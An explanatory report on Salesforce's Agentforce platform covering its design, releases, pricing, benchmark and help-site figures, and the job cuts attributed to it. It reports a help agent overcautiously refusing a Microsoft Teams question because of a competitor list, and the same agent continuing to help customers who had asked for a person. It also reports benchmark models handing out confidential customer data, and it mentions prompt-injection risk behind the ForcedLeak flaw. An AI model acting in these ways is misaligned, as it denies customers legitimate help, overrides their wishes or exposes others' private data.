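# Salesforce Agentforce, the job cuts attributed to it, and the ForcedLeak flaw

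## What Agentforce is and how its agents work

Agentforce is a platform on which companies build AI agents to answer customers, follow up sales enquiries and act on company records. Its maker, Salesforce, is a San Francisco software company best known for customer relationship management (CRM) systems, which store records of customers, sales and support cases. One common record is the lead, a possible customer such as someone who filled in a form on a company's website. For most of Salesforce's history, its software organized these records and people did the work on them.

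Agentforce gives part of that work to a large language model, an AI model that is trained on text and, on its own, can only produce text. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out steps towards a goal, such as looking up a record or sending a reply. The steps available to an Agentforce agent are called "actions", which are operations it has permission to run, such as querying records or starting a workflow.

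### The break with copilots

When Salesforce unveiled Agentforce on 12 September 2024, much of the AI sold to businesses took the form of "copilots", assistants that draft or summarise when an employee asks. In its launch release, Salesforce (2024) called copilots outdated because they rely on human requests and struggle with tasks of several steps. Salesforce says an Agentforce agent finds the data it needs, makes a plan and carries it out without a person stepping in. The following week, chief executive Marc Benioff told the audience at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference, that copilots had been "hit-and-miss", according to ITP's *Salesforce’s major AI pivot with Agentforce*. SiliconANGLE's *High-wire act* (2024) reports that Benioff also called the launch Salesforce's "Waymo moment", a reference to the driverless taxis on the streets outside.

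The distinction between copilots and agents was less clear than the speeches suggested. In the same release, Salesforce upgraded its own copilot, Einstein Copilot, and renamed it Agentforce, though it was still an assistant for employees. So from the start, the name has covered both an assistant that employees consult and an agent that deals with customers without supervision. The two differ mainly in what they are permitted to do. An agent can issue a refund if an administrator has given it that action, while a copilot drafts the refund email for a person to send.

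### The parts

The Atlas Reasoning Engine is Salesforce's name for the part of Agentforce that interprets a request, retrieves data and selects actions. This part is built around language models, with search, business rules and workflows attached. Nyberg and Mui's *Inside the Brain of Agentforce* divides an agent into three components. "State" is its memory of past interactions and user data. "Flow" is the logic that determines the next step. "Side effects" are the changes the agent makes outside the conversation, such as updating a record.

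An administrator at the customer company sets up the agent in Agent Builder, first defining topics, which are jobs for the agent, such as order enquiries. Each topic contains instructions in ordinary language and a library of actions the agent can choose from. Many of the actions already exist, because companies can reuse automations they built in Flow (Salesforce's low-code workflow tool), Apex (its programming language) or MuleSoft (its software for connecting other systems). A language model reads the instructions and usually follows them, whereas the actions are conventional software and do the same thing every time they receive the same input.

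Company data reaches the agent through Data Cloud, a Salesforce product that brings together customer information from many systems, in some cases without copying it. The agent uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant passages and records and adds them to the text that the model reads before it answers. The answers can therefore be only as good as the records. Martin Schneider, an analyst, warned in Constellation Research's *Salesforce launches Agentforce 2.0 as it ramps its release cadence* that CRM data can be incomplete and inaccurate. Retrieval also creates a security risk, because the model reads its own instructions and outsiders' words as one stream of text. This weakness was behind the ForcedLeak flaw of 2025.

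The Einstein Trust Layer is Salesforce's set of safeguards around its use of language models. Salesforce's *Dreamforce 2024* (2024) lists it, with Data Cloud, among the foundations of the company's industry-specific AI products. *Agentforce Atlas*, a guide by the consultancy Tectonic, describes checking an agent's reply for toxic language and bias and masking personal information before a customer sees it. These checks concern the wording of a reply. Whether the agent should have run a particular action depends instead on the permissions and rules that the administrator has set.

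The last part is a human employee who can take over a conversation from the agent. The agent passes along a summary, an overview of the customer's details and a recommended next step.

### A late order, step by step

Suppose a customer of an online shop types into the chat window: my order should have come on Tuesday, where is it?

The Atlas Reasoning Engine first uses a language model to evaluate the message and refine it with context, such as who the customer is. The model also matches the message to a topic, choosing only from those the administrator wrote. If there is no topic for orders, the agent does not handle them.

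The next step is retrieval. According to a Salesforce article of 17 December 2024, the engine evaluates each passage that the search returns, reranks the passages by relevance and composes its answer only from the relevant ones. Here they might include the shop's delivery policy. The system determines which passages are relevant, but only within the data that the administrator has already allowed the agent to reach.

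The policy does not include the parcel's location, so the model plans another step and selects the order-lookup action. Ordinary software then queries the order record and returns the result, for example that the parcel left the warehouse late and should arrive on Friday. The model turns this into a sentence or two. In later versions of Agentforce, the engine also assesses its own draft and, if the answer falls short, searches again or uses another tool. Salesforce calls this cycle the "agentic loop". The engine may also ask the customer for a missing detail, such as an order number.

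Now the customer asks for a refund of the delivery charge. If the shop's refund rule exists only as an instruction ("refund delivery when a parcel is more than three days late"), the language model decides whether the case qualifies, and it can decide wrongly or approve the refund because the customer keeps asking. If the shop has written the rule into the refund action itself, code compares the dates and the model does not affect the result. The customer sees the same outcome from both designs when the model decides correctly.

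After the wording checks, the agent sends the reply and logs the exchange on the customer's record. If the customer is still unhappy or asks for something outside the agent's topics, an employee takes over the conversation. The shop can let the model determine when this happens or set a fixed rule.

### Five versions in thirteen months

Salesforce unveiled Agentforce in September 2024. The launch release scheduled general availability for 25 October, for service and sales only, with some components of the Atlas Reasoning Engine to follow in February 2025.

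Salesforce (2024) announced Agentforce 2.0 on 17 December 2024 and scheduled the full release for February 2025. The new version added a library of ready-made skills, let employees call on agents inside Slack (Salesforce's workplace messaging app) and extended agents' actions to outside systems through MuleSoft. Administrators could describe an agent in a sentence and have Agent Builder draft its topics and instructions. The bigger change was to retrieval. Simple questions would still get quick answers, but for harder ones the Atlas Reasoning Engine would refine the query, draw on passages labelled with extra business context, check its own response and cite its sources. These extra steps took more time, and Schneider noted that some users already complained of slow performance, which they blamed on the number of round trips between the engine and the data systems.

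Salesforce released an intermediate version, Agentforce 2dx, in March 2025. It let companies embed agents in any workflow, so that an event in the system could trigger an agent without a typed message.

When Salesforce (2025) announced Agentforce 3 on 23 June, it conceded that companies could not see what their agents were doing. To fix this, it introduced Command Center, a monitoring console due that August, which tracks error rates, delays and how often agents escalate to humans. Agentforce 3 also added support for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents connect to outside tools without custom code. Customers could now choose their language model, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet running inside Salesforce's security boundary. Traffic could also switch automatically to another provider if one slowed down or failed.

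Salesforce announced Agentforce 360 on 13 October 2025. The company's *Welcome to the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) introduced "hybrid reasoning", which combines fixed workflows with the flexible output of a language model, along with voice conversations and a new name for the data layer, Data 360. Developers write the fixed workflows in a language called Agent Script. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that companies can use it to set exact procedures for refund policies or for qualifying leads. TechBriefly's *Salesforce unveils Agentforce 360 with new AI agent tools* (2025) described the language's core as "if/then" logic and said a beta release was due in November. On Salesforce's Japanese developer blog, Inaba (2025) explained in *AIエージェント開発の悩みを解決!Agent Scriptとハイブリッド推論のすすめ* that both parts are needed because language models are good at interpreting what people write, but refunds and loan applications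 have to follow a strict sequence of steps.

This partly reversed Salesforce's earlier pitch. In 2024 the company sold its service agent on the promise that it needed no preprogrammed scenarios. Nyberg and Mui also saw it as a strength of the Atlas Reasoning Engine that engineers could state what an agent should do instead of coding each behaviour with conditional statements, which they considered hard to scale. A year after launch, Salesforce was promoting conditional statements as a major feature. In the late-order example, Agent Script gives the shop another place to put its refund rule so that applying it isn't left to the model.

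### From conversations to credits and seats

At launch, Agentforce cost $2 per conversation before volume discounts. Charging per conversation was easy to understand but rather crude, since a one-line answer cost as much as a long exchange with several lookups. It also suited customer service better than internal work, where an agent may run in the background without holding a conversation.

Salesforce began to move away from it within months. In late 2024 Brian Millham, then the company's president and chief operating officer, told investors that pricing would eventually combine a platform charge with universal credits that customers could use across workflows, according to Constellation Research. The company then introduced Flex Credits, which Constellation Research's *Salesforce launches Agentforce 3, Command Center for visibility* lists among the moves leading up to the June 2025 release.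 Agentforce 3 added the option of a per-user price that covers unlimited actions by agents serving a company's own employees. By September 2026 Salesforce was tying its pricing to business results, according to *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* (Knight, 2026). Charging for results shifts some of the risk of a poor agent from the customer to Salesforce, but the two must agree on what counts as a result.

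### "Twice as relevant, 33% more accurate"

Salesforce's best-known performance claim from this period is that the Atlas Reasoning Engine doubled the relevance of responses and raised accuracy by 33%. The company's figures do not appear in its September 2024 launch release. Nyberg and Mui attribute them to "early pilots" in customer service, and Claire Cheng, a Salesforce vice president, repeated them in the company's article of 17 December.

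The two accounts differ slightly. Nyberg and Mui compared Atlas with both competitors' products and systems that customers had built themselves, and referred to "end-to-end accuracy". Cheng compared it only with do-it-yourself systems and spoke of the accuracy of answers. Neither account describes a method, including the number of questions, the scoring rule or the names of any rivals. It is also unclear whether the 33% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If an older system answered 60% of questions correctly, a relative gain of 33% would bring the score to about 80%, and a gain of 33 percentage points would bring it to 93%.

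Some of the supporting evidence may come from very few customers. Nyberg and Mui mention a large travel and entertainment company whose relevance scores nearly doubled when it tried Atlas in place of a system built with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. VentureBeat's *Salesforce's Agentforce* reports a similar claim from Benioff, that Disney had found Atlas twice as accurate as the AI it was using from another very large vendor. These could well be the same test, although Nyberg and Mui don't name the company. The 33% is a marketing figure that outsiders can't reproduce, because no method has been published.

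### The product in 2026

On 15 June 2026 Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, the customer service company formerly called Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Fin sells an AI agent that answers customers by chat, email, phone and messaging apps, and it runs on models the company trained specifically for customer support. *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that the purchase closed on 10 September. Fin keeps its existing customers, more than 30,000 companies, and joins Salesforce's AI Labs. When the deal closed, Salesforce (2026) presented Fin as the quick option, which works with whatever help-desk software a company already has, and Agentforce as the deeply customisable one, although in 2024 it had promised that its ready-made Agentforce agents could be running in minutes.

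Salesforce also began working more closely with Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. On 26 August, Salesforce (2026) announced Claudeforce, a partnership that lets salespeople work on their Salesforce records inside Claude, using a plugin with 37 prebuilt sales skills. The plugin routes every action through Salesforce, so the customer's business rules still apply. Within Salesforce's own products, Claude serves as a reasoning model for the Atlas Reasoning Engine and as the default model in Slack. Kelly (2026) treated the announcement as an expansion of an existing partnership, which is fair, since Claude had been an option in Agentforce since the previous summer.

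At Dreamforce 2026, in mid-September, Salesforce extended the same idea to other software. *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* (Millward, 2026) describes AIforce, a layer that lets people read and update Salesforce records from Claude, Slack and other applications under their existing permissions. Google's Gemini became generally available as a model for Agentforce's reasoning engine. Salesforce also began piloting Koa, a reasoning model for CRM work that it built on Nvidia's Nemotron models and runs on its own infrastructure. Salesforce claims that Koa matches or beats leading models on CRM actions with a third of the errors.

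## How well the agents perform in tests and in use

Salesforce's research group has tested how well language models do CRM work. Unlike the company's 33% accuracy claim, the test comes with public data and code, so outsiders can repeat it.

### A benchmark in a simulated company

In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) set up Salesforce systems for two fictional companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. They filled the systems with about 84,000 invented records. Among reviewers with CRM experience, about two-thirds rated the business version realistic or highly realistic, and 62% said the same of the consumer version.

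The benchmark has 19 tasks, with 100 questions per task for each company. They cover four skills: querying the database, finding answers in text such as emails and call transcripts, following a workflow (for example, sending a support case to the right queue), and checking a quote or proposed solution against company policy. In the single-turn version, the agent receives the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, a second language model plays a user who reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for the rest.

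Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best single-turn scores of the nine models. Its results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Skill | Business, single-turn | Business, multi-turn | Consumer, single-turn | Consumer, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | 83.0 | 54.5 | 90.0 | 40.0 |
| Policy | 41.0 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 25.8 |
| Text | 34.7 | 20.7 | 36.2 | 19.8 |
| Database | 57.6 | 38.3 | 64.9 | 35.9 |
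| Average | 54.1 | 35.1 | 58.3 | 30.0 |

The paper's main reported drop, from 58% to 35%, compares the consumer company's single-turn score with the business company's multi-turn score. The consumer company's own score roughly halved between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. The researchers read 20 of Gemini's failed conversations and found that the agent had not collected all the information it needed in nine, and that the simulated user was at fault in only one.

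The researchers also wrote 480 questions that an agent should refuse, such as requests for another customer's phone number or for unpublished prices. In the customer-facing tests, no model refused more than 3% of these under ordinary instructions. Explicitly telling the models to protect confidential information raised refusal rates, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still refused only 24% of single-turn requests, and its score on two ordinary customer-facing tasks fell from 39% to 33%. GPT-4o mini refused 63% and did no worse on the ordinary tasks, though it had scored only 8.5% on them before.

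None of these are scores for Agentforce. Huang and colleagues connected language models to a simulated Salesforce system with two search tools and a standard prompting method, without the topics, ready-made actions and fixed rules that an Agentforce administrator can set up. A careful administrator would also block the agent's access to other customers' phone numbers, so that protecting them depended less on how the model responded. The models tested, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, are also old, and the percentages describe the technology as it was in spring 2025.

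Salesforce has since tested the actual product on its own support site. Stauber, who leads the team that evaluates the site's agent, says the test uses several hundred invented questions based on real support data. A tool puts them to the live agent twice a month, and a language model passes or fails each answer. To pass, an answer must be relevant, correct and complete by criteria that support engineers helped write. The pass rate was 60% in October 2025 and 76% in a later test.

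Stauber's test covers only the first answer in a conversation, so it would miss most of the problems that Huang and colleagues found in longer exchanges. The team also uses the results to improve the agent, which could raise its score on these questions more than on new ones. Marking errors can also lower the score. Stauber's staff found some "false failures", in which acceptable answers were marked wrong.

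Companies that use Agentforce may see a larger gap between testing and use. One interviewee told Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce products, that agents' accuracy typically drops from between the high 80s and 90% in companies' own tests to 50–60% when they go live. That is one person's impression, but real customers tend to ask messier questions than testers.

### What the help site counts

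Salesforce has run Agentforce on its support site, help.salesforce.com, since October 2024. In a January 2025 podcast interview, summarised in Ray Data Co's *Moonshots EP 141* (2025), Benioff said agents were settling 31,000 of 36,000 weekly enquiries, or 86%, without a human. Cloud Wars reported the same numbers. The earlier figure was 26,000, or 72%, so the improvement was 5,000 a week.

Salesforce (2025) told investors on its earnings call of 3 September that the agent had held about 1.5 million conversations in nine months. According to CRN's *Salesforce Q2 Earnings*, Benioff said that human staff had held another 1.5 million over the same period, which is about 38,000 a week. The January figure was only 5,000 enquiries a week reaching humans, so it probably left out other routes to the support staff.

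Salesforce later reported that the agent had handled 2.6 million conversations and resolved 63% of questions. The January figure of 86% was a share of incoming enquiries, while the later one seems to be a share of the agent's own conversations, so the difference does not show that performance fell.

Even so, the rate for the agent's own conversations fell. It was 84% of 380,000 requests in early 2025, according to CX Today's *Salesforce Champions Unheralded Product Growth, Closes 5,000 Agentforce Deals*, and about 77% that September, according to CRN. Around March 2026 it was 62%, according to Semjonova's *What Is Coming Next for Salesforce's Infamous Help Portal?*, which cites a talk by Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge of the site. Salesforce has since published two higher figures on undated pages. One page, *Help Agent*, gives 70% after more than four million conversations, with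 a target of 80% by the end of the year. The other gives "more than 63%" after more than five million.

A change in measurement could explain much of the fall. Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ends without a handoff to a human, and tracks separately whether the customer confirmed that the problem was solved. Under that definition, an interaction counts as resolved even if the customer receives a wrong answer and closes the window. Semjonova describes a stricter method, dating from mid-2025, that uses a closing survey on whether the agent solved the problem. Switching to the stricter method would lower the rate even if the answers stayed the same. The company's pages are also inconsistent. Tableau, a data-visualisation business that Salesforce owns, gives both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" on a single page.

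At first the agent handed only 1% of conversations to a human. Slowey told VentureBeat that the team was "high fiving each other" until it read the transcripts, which showed the agent still trying to help customers who had asked for a person. Salesforce made it easier to reach staff, and the share rose to about 5%. On 29 September 2025, it removed the site's search box and steered everyone towards the agent. It restored the box on 14 November, after users complained that the agent was slower and less reliable than search. According to Semjonova, Slowey admitted making the decision "too soon".

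The number of support cases is a better guide to how much human work the agent replaced. By July 2025 the agent had handled a million conversations and, by Salesforce's count, resolved 84% of them, but VentureBeat reported that support cases had fallen by only 5%. Salesforce says its support team receives around two million requests a year, so a 5% fall over nine months would be about 75,000 cases, or roughly one for every eleven of the 840,000 or so conversations it counted as resolved. This estimate is rough because cases might otherwise have increased (Tableau reports that site traffic rose by 2%). Still, without the agent, most customers in those conversations would probably have found the answer in a help article, or given up, without opening a case.

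### Equal satisfaction, unequal questions

Salesforce said on the September 2025 call that satisfaction scores for the agent and for human staff were "about the same". It called them "roughly the same" when it reported the 2.6 million conversations, and wrote in a later article that the agent's scores "matched" those of humans.

Equal scores do not show that the agent and the staff are equally able, because by Salesforce's description they answer different kinds of questions. *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We're Just Getting Started* says that the agent takes "routine and repetitive" questions. At an earlier milestone, Salesforce contrasted the agent's 1.7 million conversations with the "1.3 million more complex cases" that went to people. Handoffs add to the imbalance, since the staff also get the questions the agent fails to resolve, sometimes from customers who are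 already irritated.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose customers are happy with 95% of human answers to easy questions and 80% to hard ones, compared with 90% and 40% for the agent. If nine in ten of the agent's questions are easy but only one in three of the humans' are, both get an overall satisfaction score of 85%, even though humans do better on both kinds of question.

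To compare the two fairly, Salesforce could randomly assign similar questions to the agent or to a person. It would also have to account for customers who skip the survey, which Slowey acknowledged is easy to do. In a Verizon study cited by CX Dive, 88% of consumers said they were satisfied with human-led digital service and 60% with AI-only service. But they were rating service in general, while many people on Salesforce's help site are professionals with a technical question.

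### Less trust in language models

In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had begun telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as saying, "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". Parulekar said confidence had fallen because the models are inherently random and tend not to follow some instructions. Another problem was "drift", in which a user's distracting question diverts the agent from its task.

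Salesforce objected to this account. In its late-December article *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025), the company argued that adding fixed rules "isn't a step back for AI". Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that language models are "a remarkable technology", but that their ability to reason consistently can waver as processes become more complex. He said 90% consistency is "not okay" in finance or healthcare.

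Salesforce disputed the word "trust" but largely confirmed the problem. Thattai also said the company had held "from the start" that a language model alone was not enough. Computer Weekly's *Salesforce execs at TDX 25* lends some support to this claim. It describes executives playing down the models at a developer conference in 2025, months before the report. But Salesforce had pitched Agentforce differently at launch, and it announced Agent Script only about a year later.

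Accuracy of 90% per step is too low for long procedures because errors compound. If the errors are independent, an agent with that accuracy completes a five-step procedure correctly about 59% of the time and a ten-step one about 35%. Steps written as ordinary code do not add to the error in this way.

Fixed rules can fail too. Salesforce at first gave its help agent a list of competitors not to discuss, and the agent refused to answer customers who wanted to connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce because Microsoft was on the list. Also in 2025, VentureBeat reported, Slowey's team replaced the list with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest and concluded that it should "let the LLM be an LLM". This is compatible with Thattai's point, which was about multi-step business processes, because the help agent mostly answered questions, where flexibility is useful.

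### Customers, revenue and tasks

Counts of Agentforce customers depend on what is counted. CX Today reported 5,000 deals in early 2025. That October, Benioff said that more than 12,000 customers were using the product, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Customer Service Is Saving a Major Tech Company $100 Million Annually*. Two months later, Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025) gave the number of paid deals as 9,500. Later in December, Salesforce wrote that more than 18,500 organisations, about twice the number of paid deals, had "begun their transformations", a phrase that could include companies running a free trial.

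Revenue is firmer evidence, because customers have to sign a contract. Salesforce reported it as annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscription contracts in force at a given date. Agentforce's was $540 million at the end of October 2025, up 330% in a year, according to Alpha Spread. TBPN Digest (2026) gave $800 million for the following quarter. For the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which began in February 2026, CXM's *Salesforce's AI Agents Now Handle Double the Volume of Its Human Ones* gave $1.2 billion. *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the figure had passed $1.5 billion by the second quarter.

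This is fast growth from a small base. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) reports that Salesforce expects total revenue of about $46 billion for the year, and the $1.5 billion equals about 3% of that. A 330% rise to $540 million implies about $126 million a year earlier, at the end of October 2024, when Agentforce was due to have been on general sale for less than a week. Salesforce is very unlikely to have sold that much in six days, so the total most likely includes not only autonomous agents but also older AI products that it had brought under the Agentforce name.

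Salesforce published its third-quarter results on 2 December 2026. Total revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion, and Benioff said that use of the company's AI products was accelerating. But Faisal reported that the results gave no separate revenue figure for Agentforce, after four quarters in which the company had given one. The last published figure was still rising, so the omission does not prove that sales had weakened, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they had. The revenue line that Salesforce (2026) now calls "Agentforce Apps" cannot be used instead, because it also covers the company's conventional applications.

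Instead of revenue, Salesforce reported the number of tasks completed, which it calls Agentic Work Units: 7.2 billion in the quarter, up from 4 billion in the previous one. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) says that the count covers "AI agents and features", which is broader than Agentforce agents, and that the 4 billion is a restated number. The restatement makes comparisons unreliable with earlier counts, such as the 3.8 billion tasks that CXM reported in the spring for the product's entire life.

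If Salesforce counted both quarters the same way, the rise from 4 billion to 7.2 billion tasks is good evidence that customers' systems are using its AI much more. It is weak evidence of anything else, since a company can run many more tasks without paying more, and one customer request may set off several tasks. The total also doesn't measure how often the AI makes mistakes, because retrieving the wrong order would presumably count as a task just as answering the customer's question would.

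## What Benioff said about jobs and what the records show

Salesforce calls itself "customer zero" for Agentforce, and Benioff often cites the company's own staffing as evidence of what AI agents can do. His claims are mostly about software engineers and support staff, and they vary in strength between interviews. Some articles from 2026 present old claims as new.

### Engineers: "adding" and "hiring"

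Benioff made his best-known claim about jobs on 9 December 2024, in the 20VC podcast episode *Marc Benioff, Salesforce Founder* (2024). He said Salesforce was "not adding any more software engineers next year" because Agentforce and other AI tools had made its engineering teams more than 30% more productive. *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff* (Martin, 2024) changed "adding" to "hire". The two words mean different things, and Benioff has since used both.

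Early in 2025 Benioff was more tentative, telling The Logan Bartlett Show, another podcast, that Salesforce was "seriously debating" whether to hire any engineers that year, according to ITPro's *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*. He was then firmer than ever, saying "We're not going to hire any more engineers this year" in an interview published on 30 January in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff* (Evans, 2025).

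A year later Benioff made a milder claim, that engineering headcount had been "mostly flat" at about 15,000, according to ITPro's *‘They’re more productive than ever’* in January 2026. On the earnings call of 27 May 2026, transcribed by Salesforce (2026), he repeated the number and said it had held for about two years because of AI.

A company with a flat headcount can still hire many people to replace those who leave. If 8% of 15,000 engineers leave in a year, the company has to hire 1,200 to stay level. So unless almost nobody left, Salesforce kept hiring engineers throughout 2025. This fits the December 2024 statement, if "adding" meant net growth, but contradicts the one from January 2025. Only the growth in headcount stopped, although ITPro concluded that the predicted hiring freeze appeared to have come true.

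For the same reason, engineering vacancies at Salesforce do not disprove the claim in its milder form. The company was still recruiting in 2026, when it hired senior engineers from Microsoft, according to *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (Stan, 2026). It was also building a team of "forward-deployed engineers", who work inside customers' businesses to set up AI agents. The team had at least 1,000 members by March 2026, according to Semjonova's *Is Salesforce Layoff-Proofing Its Employees?* If Benioff's figure of 15,000 excludes them, Salesforce could have expanded its technical staff considerably while "engineering" stayed flat.

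Salesforce's annual reports give total headcount but do not break it down by job, so the 15,000 figure rests on Benioff's statements, which have not been consistent. In January 2025 he quoted the company's head of engineering as saying that it had "tens of thousands of engineers".

The timing also makes Agentforce an unlikely cause of the flat engineering headcount. If headcount had been flat for about two years by May 2026, the plateau began around the middle of 2024, before Salesforce unveiled Agentforce. The product had been on general sale for only about six weeks when Benioff credited it with part of the 30% gain. Other AI tools may have contributed more. On the May 2026 call, Benioff named coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Robin Washington, the chief operating and finance officer, said such tools had doubled the features and code that Salesforce shipped in a year while reducing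 defects. Doubling the output of the same number of engineers would be a strong reason not to hire more, although the amount of code is a crude measure of useful work. It would also be a success for AI coding tools in general, and customers could learn little about Agentforce from it.

The 2024 claim is still being repeated. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026), published in June, combines the "next year" and 30% from the December 2024 podcast with a recent example, a software migration that took 13 days instead of 231 with Anthropic's Claude Code. It probably attaches an old promise to new evidence. Fortune (2026) drew on the May call but described a "recruitment freeze", which again goes further than a flat headcount.

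### Support staff: from 9,000 to about 5,000

Benioff also said in December 2024 that Salesforce would have fewer support engineers the following year. In January he told Evans that the company had 9,000 support staff and planned to move about 2,000 of them into other jobs. The plan was smaller by May, when Mousicos (2025), in *Salesforce*, reported that Washington expected to redeploy 500 customer service workers that year and save $50 million, or $100,000 per person. Salesforce would still pay the redeployed workers, so the saving would presumably come from not having to recruit 500 people for the other jobs.

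That July, Benioff played down the threat to jobs. "The humans are not going away", he told Kahn (2025) in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass unemployment*. He said the models were about 90% accurate even with Salesforce's data, so people had to check their work. He asked what AI other chief executives could be using to justify big layoffs. He also said Salesforce had cut its support costs by 17%.

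In late August 2025, Benioff returned to The Logan Bartlett Show and said he had reduced support from 9,000 "heads" to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support staff* reported this as a cut made for AI agents, which is the natural reading.

Benioff could hold both views, since a support department of 5,000 still employs many people. The numbers are harder to reconcile. A fall from 9,000 to 5,000 is 44%, but the 17% saving Benioff had reported weeks earlier would correspond to only about 1,500 jobs if costs fell in line with staff. Running the agent costs money, and the people who left may have been paid less than average, but these effects would have to be large to explain the difference.

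The fall in workload doesn't match the job cuts either. If each case took as much work as before, the 5% fall in support cases that VentureBeat reported would free about 450 of 9,000 people. Agentforce may also have absorbed growth in demand or shortened the cases that still reached staff, so the true effect could be several times as large, but it would have to be nearly nine times as large to account for 4,000 jobs.

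### The missing 3,000

Salesforce's explanation was much milder than Benioff's. A spokesperson told People Matters (*Salesforce says fewer support roles needed as AI cuts workload, redeploys employees*) that the number of support cases had declined and that the company no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", meaning to hire replacements for engineers who leave or change jobs. The spokesperson also said Salesforce had redeployed "hundreds" of employees into professional services, sales and customer success. According to Semjonova, the company later said Benioff had not explicitly meant that it cut 4,000 people.

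"Hundreds" of redeployed staff means fewer than 1,000, which leaves more than 3,000 of the 4,000 to explain. If they all resigned or retired between January and August 2025, a third of the department left in seven months, far more than ordinary turnover. At a hypothetical but reasonable rate of 15% a year, about 800 of 9,000 people would leave in that time. Adding as many as 999 redeployed staff brings the total to about 1,800 and leaves about 2,200 unexplained.

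Layoffs could account for some of the unexplained support jobs. *Salesforce Reportedly Laying Off 1K Workers While Adding AI-Focused Sales Roles* (Shein, 2025) relayed a Bloomberg report in February 2025 that Salesforce was eliminating 1,000 jobs, though the company had not said where. Even if all 1,000 had been in support, more than 1,000 others would remain unexplained. Benioff's 9,000 may have included contractors, or Salesforce may have moved whole teams to a different part of the organisation. He may also have been rounding generously. Salesforce has not published a breakdown that would settle the matter.

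The company's case is strongest when it describes individual employees. One support engineer in India moved to contract renewals, where she could resolve the technical complaints that customers gave as reasons for leaving. Others became "success architects", who advise customers on using the software. Salesforce says it gave staff time to train during working hours and that managers often rated them among their best hires. Stauber, whose team tests the help-site agent, needed to double its evaluation unit and recruited internally, according to Semjonova. Salesforce chose these success stories, but the jobs are real, and some exist because of the agents.

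### Headcount and layoff notices

The company as a whole has grown. The table shows its workforce on 31 January of each year. The figures up to 2025 come from Stock Analysis' *Salesforce, Inc. (LON:0QYJ)*, and the last one comes from Salesforce's annual report.

| Year | Employees | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 56,606 | +7,606 |
| 2022 | 73,541 | +16,935 |
| 2023 | 79,390 | +5,849 |
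| 2024 | 72,682 | −6,708 |
| 2025 | 76,453 | +3,771 |
| 2026 | 83,334 | +6,881 |

Total headcount rose by 9%, to its highest level in the table, in the year when Benioff said that support had shrunk by 4,000. Part of the increase came from buying Informatica, a data-management company, late in the financial year, and part came from sales hiring. In December 2024 Benioff planned to add 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople. By May 2025 Salesforce expected its sales force of 13,000 to grow by 22%, or nearly 2,900 people, and in January 2026 Benioff said the company had hired 20% more account executives.

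These figures allow a rough check on the 4,000. If support lost that many people and engineering stayed flat, other departments must have gained about 10,900 for the total to rise by 6,881. The sales plan accounts for nearly 2,900 of those, leaving about 8,000 for Informatica's staff and everyone else. That is possible, but the increase is easier to explain if many of the 4,000 stayed at Salesforce in other jobs. Kanchwala, in *'To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement'*, says the company redeployed "roughly 4,000 roles", but Salesforce's own figure is "hundreds".

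Layoff notices give firmer evidence about particular cuts. US employers generally have to notify state authorities before a large layoff. In September 2025, shortly after the "less heads" interview, Salesforce cut 93 jobs in Washington state, according to Stan. Such notices cannot confirm or refute the 4,000 figure because they leave out people who resign and are not replaced, as well as staff abroad, who make up about half of the workforce.

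More cuts followed in 2026, including a June round that affected the teams behind Agentforce, MuleSoft and Marketing Cloud, according to Sunil (2026), in *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts*. The third round of the year came in August and cut 133 jobs, 59 in Washington state and 74 in San Francisco. (Kanchwala gives 86 for California.) Stan found no mention of AI in the filings. According to the Washington notice, the cuts are permanent and do not result from relocation or contracting out. Many of the Washington jobs were in engineering, including a senior vice president role, and KIRO 7's *Salesforce to lay off 59 employees in Seattle and Bellevue* (2026) also lists marketing staff and product managers.

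A legal notice that doesn't mention AI is weak evidence that AI played no part, but nothing in the filings links these cuts to customer support agents. IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) made that link in its headline by quoting "I need less heads", a remark about support staff that was then a year old.

Another round of layoffs followed in November 2026. Kanchwala reports that it included a senior manager of IT compliance with 12 years at the company, and that Salesforce had not disclosed how many people it laid off. Salesforce therefore cut some staff as well as redeploying others. On the May call, Washington had already attributed a change in the company's profit-margin forecast largely to higher restructuring costs.

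### "30% to 50%" of the work

Benioff's broadest claim is that AI does 30% to 50% of all the work at Salesforce. When Kahn asked in July 2025 what that looked like, Benioff talked about support conversations and sales leads but did not explain how anyone had calculated the share.

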